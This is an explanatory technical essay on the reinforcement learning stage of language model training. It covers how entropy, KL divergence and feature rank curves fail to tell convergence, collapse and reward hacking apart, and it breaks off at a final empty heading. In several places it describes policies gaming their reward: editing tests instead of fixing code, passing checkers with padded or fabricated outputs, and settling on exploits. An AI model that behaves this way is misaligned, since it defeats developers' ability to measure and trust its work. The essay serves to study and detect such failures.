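# Why the Same Training Signals Can Mean Convergence, Collapse or Exploitation

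## What a training run records

A large language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Most current recipes then add a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage can take weeks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the developers of Olmo 3.1, an openly documented model, kept one run going for an extra 21 days on 224 GPUs.

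A model writes too much during a training run for anyone to read it all, so the people in charge track a few measurements. The three that matter most here are the entropy of the model's outputs (how uncertain they are), their KL divergence from the starting model's outputs (how far they have moved), and the rank of the model's internal features (how many independent directions they use). The same change in any of these can have very different causes. For example, entropy may fall because the model has learned its task, because it has lost variety it still needs, or because it has settled on outputs that score well due to a flaw in the scoring.

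### One step of reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given an input.

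One common way of training such a policy is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. In the experiments of Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, each step begins with 32 maths problems, and the model writes eight answers to each. A checker then gives every answer a reward, say 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The software compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem:

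advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making tokens in the correct answers more probable and tokens in the wrong answers less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that didn't affect whether the answer was correct. The software then moves on to the next batch of problems.

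The standard deviation in that formula is the reward spread. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. *Training Metrics*, documentation for the training library verl-omni, defines a separate curve for the share of such groups. It describes a share that stays above one half as a sign that the reward has nearly reached its maximum or that the tasks do not suit the model.

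### The reward and the goal behind it

Developers want a model that reasons soundly or helps its users, but no program measures this true goal directly. Training instead maximises a proxy reward, a score that comes either from a reward model (a second network that has learned from human preferences) or from an automatic checker that compares final results or runs tests on code.

Checkers can also reward poor outputs. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes outputs in which a model repeats itself at length and then states the correct result. The checker accepts these, so the developers had to detect the repetition separately and set the reward to zero. The gap between reward and quality is wider with learned reward models. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the proxy reward keeps rising while actual quality peaks and then declines.

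Developers therefore need points of comparison outside the reward to judge how a run is going. They can compare the model with the starting model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. They can also track a held-out score, which measures performance on tasks that training did not use, graded by a different checker where possible.

A held-out score is often pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. Larger values of k can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half of the time. At k = 8, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores 99.6%, because the chance that eight independent tries all fail is only 0.4%.

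A model's abilities can change greatly even when its reward curve shows no upward trend. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, assigned rewards at random, so that no kind of answer could earn more than another on average. In one set of runs they also replaced the maths questions with random tokens and kept only the surrounding instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on held-out problems in the best of 32 such runs, though the best run overstates the typical gain.

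### Entropy, KL divergence and rank

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over possible tokens x, with ln the natural logarithm,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. If p is the policy's distribution and q the starting model's,

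KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

This is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as p puts probability where q had little.

A small case shows both at work. A prompt asks for 7 × 8, and only three next tokens have any probability.

| Next token | Starting model (q) | Policy after training (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 54 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 58 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The starting model's entropy is 0.50 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. The trained policy's entropy is 0.80 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.64 nats. The KL divergence of the policy from the starting model is 0.80 × ln 1.6 + 2 × 0.10 × ln 0.4, or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19 nats. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them gives 0.22 nats.

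Entropy in real runs is usually much lower than in this example, because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a sentence. The runs that Xu and colleagues studied began at about 0.25 nats per token, roughly the entropy of a choice between two options at 93% and 7%. The software logs token entropy, averaged over all positions in the sampled answers, which is different from uncertainty over complete answers. Even the token figure may be rough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that its entropy plot shows a token-level approximation. KL figures for whole models are generally estimates too, because nobody can sum over every possible answer.

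Rank is measured on a model's internal features, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. The lists for many tokens, stacked as rows, form a table, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. If a table has three columns and the third is always the sum of the first two, its rank is 2, because the third column adds nothing new. In a real model hardly any column is an exact combination of others, so researchers use an effective rank, which has several formulas and counts only directions that the features use to a non-negligible extent.

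### What the dashboard shows

Training software draws its curves on a dashboard that updates as the run proceeds. The selection varies, but a typical one has these six:

- Reward, the average score of the answers in the current batch.
- Reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards within each group of answers to one prompt.
- Entropy, in the token-level sense above.
- KL divergence, usually of the policy from the starting model.
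- Output length, the average number of tokens in an answer.
- Gradient size, the overall magnitude of the weight change that the step calls for, before the software scales it.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, treats response length, reward, entropy and the average probability of the generated tokens as essential indicators. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a book about runs on one or a few GPUs, recommends recording the reward and its spread, entropy, KL divergence, gradient size and the rate of badly formatted outputs.

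Curves with the same label can measure different things. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of another training library, defines reward spread over the whole batch. Suppose the model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half. The batch-wide spread is then 0.5, which looks like a useful signal, although every group has zero spread and the model learns nothing from the step. The KL curve in RLinf's *Training Metrics* measures how far the policy has moved from its own previous version, so it could stay low throughout a run that drifts steadily away from its starting model in small steps.

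Some training runs have no KL curve. Many recipes penalise KL divergence from the starting model to keep the policy close to it, but Hugging Face's software logs the divergence only when that penalty is switched on, and it is off by default. *PopuLoRA* (2026), a study of models that set problems for one another, omits the KL plot for this reason. Rank is recorded even less often. None of the twenty or so metrics that Hugging Face lists concerns it, and it remains mostly a research measurement because someone has to collect the internal features and analyse them separately.

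### Why people rely on the curves

Practitioners record these signals mostly because doing so takes little extra computation. The software already computes token probabilities to update the model, and Verma calculates entropy from them in two lines of code. KL divergence from the starting model takes somewhat more computation, since the frozen copy has to process the same text, but it is still available at every step. Verma calls the dashboard "the cheapest insurance in RL" and reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble there 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. That early warning explains the dashboard's appeal, though the report reflects one practitioner's experience with fairly small models.

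Checking the true goal is slow by comparison. For one supervised stage of Olmo 3, Lambert quotes the developers as spending 36 hours on training and then about 12 more on evaluation, merging and confirming checkpoints (saved copies of the model). If the true goal involves human judgement, someone also has to find people to do the judging. A quick evaluation may be too imprecise to be useful. By Verma's figures, a test of 36 questions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way when accuracy is near 50%, against 4.4 points for 500 questions. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on trivia questions in the small test and 55.6% in the larger one.

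So developers draw different conclusions from the curves that are easy to record. Xu and colleagues saw entropy drop from 0.25 to nearly zero, most of it within 50 steps, and diagnosed collapse. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also reports falling entropy early in a run, along with a smooth rise in KL divergence and a late decline in gradient size, but interprets these as signs of stable training that approaches a solution. The size and speed of the drop may matter, but researchers also interpret KL divergence in opposite ways. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in the run that succeeded, while a run where it stayed at or below 0.003 had barely changed the policy. Lambert notes that researchers watch the same quantity because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

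A model can also get worse while some of its training curves look stable. In the reinforcement-learning experiment of *Autorubric* (2026), KL divergence stayed bounded and the outputs kept their required format, but the score on separate validation prompts rose to 0.795 at step 25 and then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Entropy also fell in the later part of the run, so in this case falling entropy did coincide with harm.

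The log of a training run shows how little we can conclude from the numbers alone. These readings come from *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026), for a model with 3 billion parameters. The entropy column is normalised, so its values can't be compared with the entropies given in nats above.

| Step | pass@1 | Reward | Reward spread | KL per token | Entropy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
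| 30 | 0.858 | 6.93 | 0.60 | 0.0040 | 0.023 | 213 |
| 60 | 0.844 | 7.20 | 0.12 | 0.0082 | 0.011 | 242 |
| 90 | 0.858 | 6.78 | 0.16 | 0.0047 | 0.025 | 250 |
| 120 | 0.854 | 7.04 | 0.49 | 0.0054 | 0.009 | 212 |
| 150 | 0.854 | 6.82 | 0.20 | 0.0224 | 0.011 | 224 |

Individual readings fluctuate. For example, entropy is higher at step 90 than at step 30. From the first row to the last, though, entropy halves, reward spread falls by two thirds and KL divergence grows more than fivefold, while accuracy barely changes. This log could come from a model that had little left to learn or from one that stopped learning while it still had plenty to learn.

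The formulas don't take correctness into account, so they can't be used to choose between the two. Suppose the starting model in the multiplication example had assigned the probability of 0.50 to 54, a wrong answer, instead of 56, and training had raised it to 0.80. Entropy would still have fallen from 1.04 to 0.64, and KL divergence would still be 0.19.

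## Convergence, collapse and exploitation defined, and why one curve fits all three

A policy has converged if its behaviour has settled. It has collapsed if it has lost variety or ability that it still needed. It is exploiting the proxy reward if that reward and the true goal have diverged. A policy can meet more than one of these conditions at once, so judging a training run means checking for each separately.

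### Convergence

A policy has converged when it has settled on behaviour that serves the true goal and further training changes little. A flat curve can be evidence that the policy has settled, but someone has to check separately whether its behaviour serves the true goal.

When a policy settles also depends on how the developers train it. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, distinguish natural convergence from premature convergence, where useful progress stops even though a different algorithm could reach a better solution. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems at three levels of "sharpness", which is the reward gap between good and bad answers divided by β, the weight on the KL penalty. Accuracy levelled off earliest at a sharpness of 5,000. It levelled off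 latest at 200, but the model learned so slowly that it also finished with lower accuracy. So the step at which a curve flattens depends partly on the settings, and levelling off later doesn't always mean reaching higher accuracy.

### Collapse

A policy has collapsed when it has lost something it still needed: variety, responsiveness to its input, or the ability to learn. A loss of variety alone doesn't show collapse, because successful training also removes variety.

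*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) measures variety by the effective number of solution modes and defines collapse as a substantial drop in that number. A solution mode is a group of correct and soundly reasoned answers to a problem that share the same core strategy. The effective number of modes is e raised to the entropy of the distribution over modes, so four equally common strategies count as 4, while four strategies at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. The paper calls collapse harmful only if pass@k for large k, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, also drops. By this measure, a model has not collapsed if it moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, or if it keeps all its strategies but settles on one wording for each.

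Models can lose responsiveness while keeping variety. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose reasoning still differed from sample to sample but hardly depended on the task.

Loss of plasticity is a different kind of damage from producing narrow outputs. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network's diminished ability to fit new objectives after training on a different one. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), it is particularly pronounced in reinforcement learning, where the data keep changing along with the policy. Developers can check for narrow outputs by sampling from the model, but to check for plasticity they have to train it on something new and see how well it learns.

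People often confuse entropy collapse with loss of plasticity. Verma describes a feedback loop in which training reinforces successful attempts and so lowers entropy. The model then finds fewer new successes, and training reinforces an even narrower set. Verma says the loop ends in "a confident, committed, no-longer-learning model". But a model can stop learning with its plasticity intact because its answers to each prompt all earn the same reward. Harder prompts might get such a model learning again, but they would help much less if it had lost plasticity.

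But narrow outputs can contribute to a loss of plasticity. Grieco and colleagues studied robot control policies that choose an action by drawing from a bell curve with spread σ. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, as the spread shrinks, the expected size of the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ. The steepest curvature of the objective grows in proportion to 1/σ², so a step size that suited a broad policy becomes too large for a narrow one. These results don't apply directly to language models, which choose from a finite list of tokens. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient with respect to those scores shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches certainty.

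In practice, teams need a rule for deciding during a run whether a policy has collapsed. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to do long research tasks and stress that convergence and collapse are different events. They diagnose collapse when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. A converged policy also meets that test, since its entropy fell while it learned and its reward is flat because it has little left to gain. Their next step is more informative. They resume training from the last checkpoint before the suspected collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. If reward then climbs past the old plateau, the original policy had probably lost something it needed.

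### Exploitation

Exploitation, or reward hacking, means that the policy raises the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and P(π) for its average proxy reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

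P(π′) > P(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Switching to the attic therefore raises the proxy score but makes the owner worse off.

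Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy is safe in this sense if the policy can be any probability distribution over actions. The exceptions are when the proxy or the true reward is constant, or when both rank all policies the same way. So nearly every proxy can be exploited in principle, and the question for a given run is whether the policy has learned to exploit its proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only when optimising a reasonable proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than a base policy, such as the starting model. Without this threshold, any mediocre result of an imperfect proxy might count. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited. Commutes took far longer than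 with ordinary human driving.

The broader definition, any rise in proxy reward that does not serve the true goal, covers some cases that do not meet that threshold. Suppose a policy's true score climbs from 40 to 60, then drops to 50 as the policy learns an exploit. It still beats the starting model, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking. But exploitation caused the drop from 60 to 50, and the developers would have done better to stop training earlier.

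Reinforcement learning textbooks use "exploitation" in an unrelated sense, to mean choosing the action that currently looks best instead of exploring others. Work on language models has kept this usage, as in the title *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). A model that always gives the best answer it has found is exploiting in the textbook sense, and there may be nothing wrong with that.

### How the states combine

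The following cases show some of the combinations.

| Policy | Settled? | Lost something it needed? | Proxy and goal parted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves its problems reliably, by several methods | Yes | No | No |
| Solves easy problems by one method and has lost the methods that hard ones require | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always edits the tests instead of fixing the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives varied answers that keep getting longer because the reward model favours length | No | No | Yes |

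Optimisation theorists say that a policy has converged whenever it stops changing, so they would say that the policy that edits tests has converged on an exploit. Under the narrower definition, which also requires behaviour that serves the true goal, that policy has stopped changing but has not converged.

A single model can also be in different states on different prompts. For instance, it might have converged on arithmetic while exploiting the checker on programming tasks, and the dashboard averages over both.

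### Why entropy and rank cannot identify the state

The argument has three premises:

1. Entropy depends on how concentrated a distribution is, not on which outputs have the probability.
2. The rank of a model's features stays the same when the features are rotated, whatever the directions represent.
3. Whether a state is good depends on which outputs have the probability.
4. So entropy and rank alone cannot identify the state.

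The multiplication example illustrated the first premise. Swapping the probabilities of two outputs doesn't change the entropy, because the formula adds the same terms in a different order. Yu and colleagues make the same point about the entropy of success and failure, which approaches zero as either becomes certain. A policy that succeeds 98% of the time and one that fails 98% of the time both have an outcome entropy of 0.098 nats.

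Formulas for effective rank typically use only the singular values of the table of internal features, which has one row per token. These values measure how strongly the features extend along each independent direction. Rotating the features applies the same rotation to every row, which preserves the rows' lengths and the angles between them. The singular values therefore don't change, and neither does any effective rank computed from them alone. One common formula, which Grieco and colleagues apply to a matrix of second derivatives, counts how many of the largest singular values it takes to reach a chosen share of their total.

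A network might have one strong direction that tracks whether a proof step is valid and one weak direction that tracks answer length. A quarter turn can swap their roles without changing the rank, so that the network represents length strongly and validity weakly.

The argument shows that the same readings can occur in different states, but not how often this happens or that training would ever reach the bad states. The curves are still useful, because a sudden change is a good reason to inspect the outputs.

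### A policy with three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a right one, a passable one, and an exploit, which is worthless but passes the checker. Under the true goal they are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, but under the proxy reward they score 1, 0.5 and 1. Each answer is a single token, so token entropy and sequence entropy are the same. The policy starts with a probability of one third on each answer, and training raises one of them to 0.98 and lowers the other two to 0.01 each.

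The final entropy is 0.98 × 0.020 + 2 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.11 nats, whichever answer wins. If the starting model is uniform, the KL divergence from it equals the drop in entropy, so it doesn't depend on which answer wins either.

| Winning answer | Entropy | KL from start | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 1.10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
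| Passable | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Exploit | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.015 |

If the right answer wins, the policy has converged, provided that nobody needs the alternatives. If the passable answer wins, the policy has collapsed, because it has nearly lost a better answer that it used to give a third of the time. This collapse would show up in the reward curve as a fall in the average from 0.83 to 0.51. But the curve looks the same whether the right answer or the exploit wins. Their rows both have a reward spread of 0.05 and differ only in the last column, which no dashboard shows.

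A flawed proxy can give good and bad answers the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

It may seem odd that training would pick one of two equally rewarded answers. The reward itself gives no reason to. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that under a pass-or-fail reward, every distribution over accepted answers earns the maximum, whether it covers all of them or just one. The learning process can favour one anyway. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and improves in very small steps. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they find that

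rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If both outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one gets the larger push, which makes it more probable still. Which one wins out depends on the starting probabilities, not on quality. In the three-answer case, this drift slows as the passable answer disappears, because the advantages of the other two approach zero. Real updates also contain sampling noise, which can break a tie in either direction. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, and the policy put most of its probability on one of them.

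A KL penalty counteracts this drift, but it cannot tell a right answer from an exploit either. As both Jia and colleagues and Dymetman explain, the ideal policy under a penalty of weight β gives each answer y a probability proportional to

q(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where q is the starting model and r is the reward. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.001, the better answer's odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. With no gap, the factor is 1. If the right answer and the exploit start out equally likely, they therefore stay equally likely, and the ideal policy cheats about half the time. Actual networks may do worse than this ideal. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the ideal distribution, lowering β tends to push it towards a small number of accepted answers.

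### An objection from KL divergence

KL divergence doesn't fit the first premise, because it compares each output's probability with its starting probability. In the example, the divergence was the same whichever answer won only because the start was uniform. Suppose the policy begins at 0.6 on the right answer, 0.3 on the passable one and 0.1 on the exploit. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats if the policy ends with 0.98 on the right answer, and 2.16 nats if it ends with 0.98 on the exploit. A developer might conclude that a warning at 1 nat would catch the exploit.

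That works only if exploits start out rare and right answers start out common. Raising an answer from a starting probability q to certainty takes −ln q nats, so a large value means the winning answer was unlikely under the starting model. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the figures would swap too, with 2.16 nats for the right answer and 0.42 for the exploit.

On hard problems, the right answer is often an unusual one, and training is meant to make it common. If the starting model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence from the starting model of at least 4.6 nats on that problem. Stopping runs at a 1-nat warning would therefore cut off the ones in which the model learned the most.

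Exploits can also involve little KL divergence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses a kind of training that rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. The KL penalty is summed over tokens, so changing only the few tokens of the final answer adds much less to it than changing the whole chain of reasoning. The model can therefore get most of the reward by settling on one final answer, correct or not, while the KL penalty stays small.

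Small changes can also accumulate over many decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a policy that gives insulin to patients with diabetes, using a proxy that penalised insulin's cost. The policy became slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each decision. Its choices stayed close to those of the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

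KL divergence is informative for someone who already knows how probable the good and bad answers were at the start. Finding that out requires looking at the outputs, because the curve doesn't show it.

### Early commitment to a poor action

Training can drive a policy to a suboptimal solution with little variety, even though each update favours what scores well. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that researchers in classical reinforcement learning have long known this. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that bad endpoints are unlikely in training.

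In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues studied a problem much like the three-answer example. A policy repeatedly picks one of three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The best action started at a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst at 88%. They trained the policy with natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so a rare action causes a large change when it is sampled. In some runs, the probability of the second-best action rose to nearly 100% and stayed there.

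Whether this happened depended on the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward before an update. In GRPO it is the group average. With a very low baseline, every action looks better than expected, so whatever the policy samples becomes more likely to be sampled again. Chung and colleagues showed this with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so that even the worthless action counted as a gain. In 100 trials at each of three step sizes, the policy ended up on the worthless action 5%, 14% and 22% of the time, from the smallest step size to the largest. Entropy goes to zero as a policy becomes certain, whether it has settled on the good action or the worthless one.

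*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that under natural policy gradient without a baseline, every action, including the worst, has some chance of ending up with a probability of 1. The same holds for a variant that gives every update the same size.

Their explanation rests on what they call the committal rate. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) restates it as how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the policy happens to sample that action every time. If the chance of trying anything else starts at 1/2 and halves with each sample, the chance of never trying anything else is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, or about 29%. If the chance of trying something else falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the product goes to zero, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually.

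Plain policy gradient, which doesn't divide by the probability, commits slowly enough to avoid settling on a worse action. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it reaches the action with the highest average reward with probability 1, at any constant learning rate. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that natural policy gradient can also be guaranteed to find the best action, using the policy's current average reward as a baseline subtracted from each reward. This is somewhat reassuring about GRPO, since its group average estimates the same quantity.

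These proofs offer limited reassurance because they concern a handful of actions and an unlimited number of steps, while a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts and may train for only a few hundred steps. Mei and colleagues also showed that, without outside information about which actions are best, an algorithm that is certain to find the best action can close the gap to the highest reward no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

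The proof in *Small steps no more* also assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, which excludes ties between an exploit and a right answer. The "best" action in these theorems is the one with the highest reward in training, which for a language model is the proxy reward. If an exploit scores slightly higher than the right answer, an algorithm that is certain to find the best action will end up on the exploit, with zero entropy.

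## Falling entropy and the kinds of uncertainty it can remove

In the examples so far, an answer was a single token or action, so there was only one entropy to measure. Real answers are hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and researchers use "entropy" for at least four different quantities. Training can lower one while another rises.

### Four kinds of entropy

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A model might pair the numbers (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), multiply their average by 100, or add them one at a time. It can also word each method in many ways.

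| Entropy | Uncertainty over | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The next token, averaged over positions | Whether the next word is "so" or "therefore" |
| Sequence | Complete outputs | Which exact text the model writes |
| Answer | Final results | Whether the result is 5,050 or a mistake such as 5,000 |
| Mode | Core strategies among correct, sound outputs | Pairing, averaging or adding |

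Sequence entropy is the sum of the token entropies along an output, averaged over the outputs the model writes. If every output is 1,000 tokens long and token entropy is 0.25 nats, sequence entropy is 250 nats. If the outputs grow to 2,000 tokens and token entropy drops to 0.20 nats, sequence entropy rises to 400 nats. A model that always reaches 5,050, using the three methods equally often, has zero answer entropy but a mode entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

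Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared token entropy with answer entropy in models before and after reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 outputs per maths problem and calculated answer entropy from how often each final answer appeared. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had unusually long training, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, token entropy also rose, from 0.18 to 0.29, while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

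Answer entropy fell in every comparison that Wu and colleagues made, but token entropy fell in some models and rose in others. The two measures can also rank models differently. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B, which started from the same model, but higher answer entropy on all five benchmarks. So rising token entropy doesn't show that a model's final answers remain varied. Low answer entropy doesn't show that the answers are correct either, since a model that answers 5,000 to every question has zero answer entropy.

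### Splitting entropy by success and failure

Yu and colleagues split sequence entropy according to whether the checker accepts the output. Let p be the probability of success. The text alone determines the checker's verdict, so the probability of an accepted output y is p times its probability among accepted outputs:

π(y) = p × π(y | success)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln π(y) = −ln p − ln π(y | success)

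Rejected outputs follow the same rule with 1 − p in place of p. Entropy is the average of −ln π(y) over everything the model might write, which gives

sequence entropy = h(p) + p × (success variety) + (1 − p) × (failure variety)

Here h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the model will succeed. Success variety is the entropy among accepted outputs, and failure variety is the entropy among rejected ones.

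Two runs can then reach the same total in very different ways. The figures below are in nats and are much smaller than a real model's, to keep the sums easy to follow.

| | Success rate | h(p) | Success variety | Failure variety | Sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 | 4 | 3.693 |
| Run A | 0.9 | 0.325 | 2 | 4 | 2.525 |
| Run B | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.66 | 3 | 2.523 |

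Run A's total is 0.325 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4, and Run B's is 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 3. Both come to about 2.52, so the two runs would look the same on a plot. But Run A succeeds nine times in ten and has kept all its variety among correct outputs, equivalent to about 7.4 equally likely texts. Run B succeeds no more often than before, and its variety among correct outputs has shrunk to the equivalent of 1.9 texts.

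Run B looks like collapse, but even this split can't confirm it. If all the accepted outputs are sound, success variety is mode entropy plus the variety of wording within each mode. Run B might have started with four equally common strategies (1.39 nats) and 0.61 nats of wording. In that case it has lost strategies, because 0.66 nats allows at most the equivalent of 1.9 equally common ones. Or it might have started with one strategy and 2 nats of wording, and settled on a standard wording for it.

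The token entropy on the dashboard is the token entropy of successes weighted by the success rate p, plus that of failures weighted by 1 − p. Suppose successes average 0.2 nats per token and failures 0.4. If the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the dashboard figure falls from 0.30 to 0.22, even though the entropy within each group hasn't changed.

In real models, the difference runs in the same direction as in that example. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failures than in successes for all 12 policies they compared. Harder problems alone could produce that gap, so the researchers also compared failures and successes on the same problem, using only problems that a policy sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Although there were only 40 to 57 of these per policy, the gap remained in all 12, and in 10 of them the margin of error excluded zero. Some of the fall in a typical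 entropy curve may therefore come from the model failing less often.

### How an update lowers entropy

Training works by changing the scores that the softmax function turns into token probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that for a small update

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln π(v), Δz(v))

where v runs over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and Δz(v) is the change in v's score. The covariance is positive when the update favours tokens that were already probable, and entropy then falls. It is negative when the update favours improbable tokens, and entropy then rises.

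The trained policy in the multiplication example gave 56 a probability of 0.80, and 54 and 58 a probability of 0.10 each. Raising the score of 56 by 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.033, and entropy falls by 0.033 nats. Raising the score of 54 by 0.1 instead gives a covariance of −0.017, and entropy rises by 0.017 nats.

Cui and colleagues then explain why entropy falls during training. A token's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage under plain policy gradient, and in proportion to its advantage alone under natural policy gradient. Entropy therefore falls when the outputs the model already prefers also earn high rewards. This is common early in training, when a model's confident answers tend to be correct. In their test run, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones.

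A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first step of one run, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. Cui and colleagues used this finding to design two training methods. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps all tokens but, on those with the highest covariance, penalises the policy for moving away from the one that generated the batch.

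Later tests of the mechanism seem to disagree. Yu and colleagues predicted entropy changes between neighbouring checkpoints and got the direction right in 42 of 44 cases. Predicting a fall every time might also have done well, so the predicted sizes are more informative. They explained 94% of the variation, with a median error of 13%. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found only weak correlations between covariance and entropy change in five training set-ups.

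The two groups probably tested different steps of the argument. Yu and colleagues used changes in the scores, so their result mostly confirms that the approximation is accurate. Jin and colleagues replaced score changes with advantages, as the second step allows. They suggest that this step fails in practice because the derivation assumes a simple optimiser, while real training uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to past gradients. So the formula describes very well how entropy falls, but advantages alone are a poor predictor of when it will fall.

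### A formula that ties entropy to accuracy

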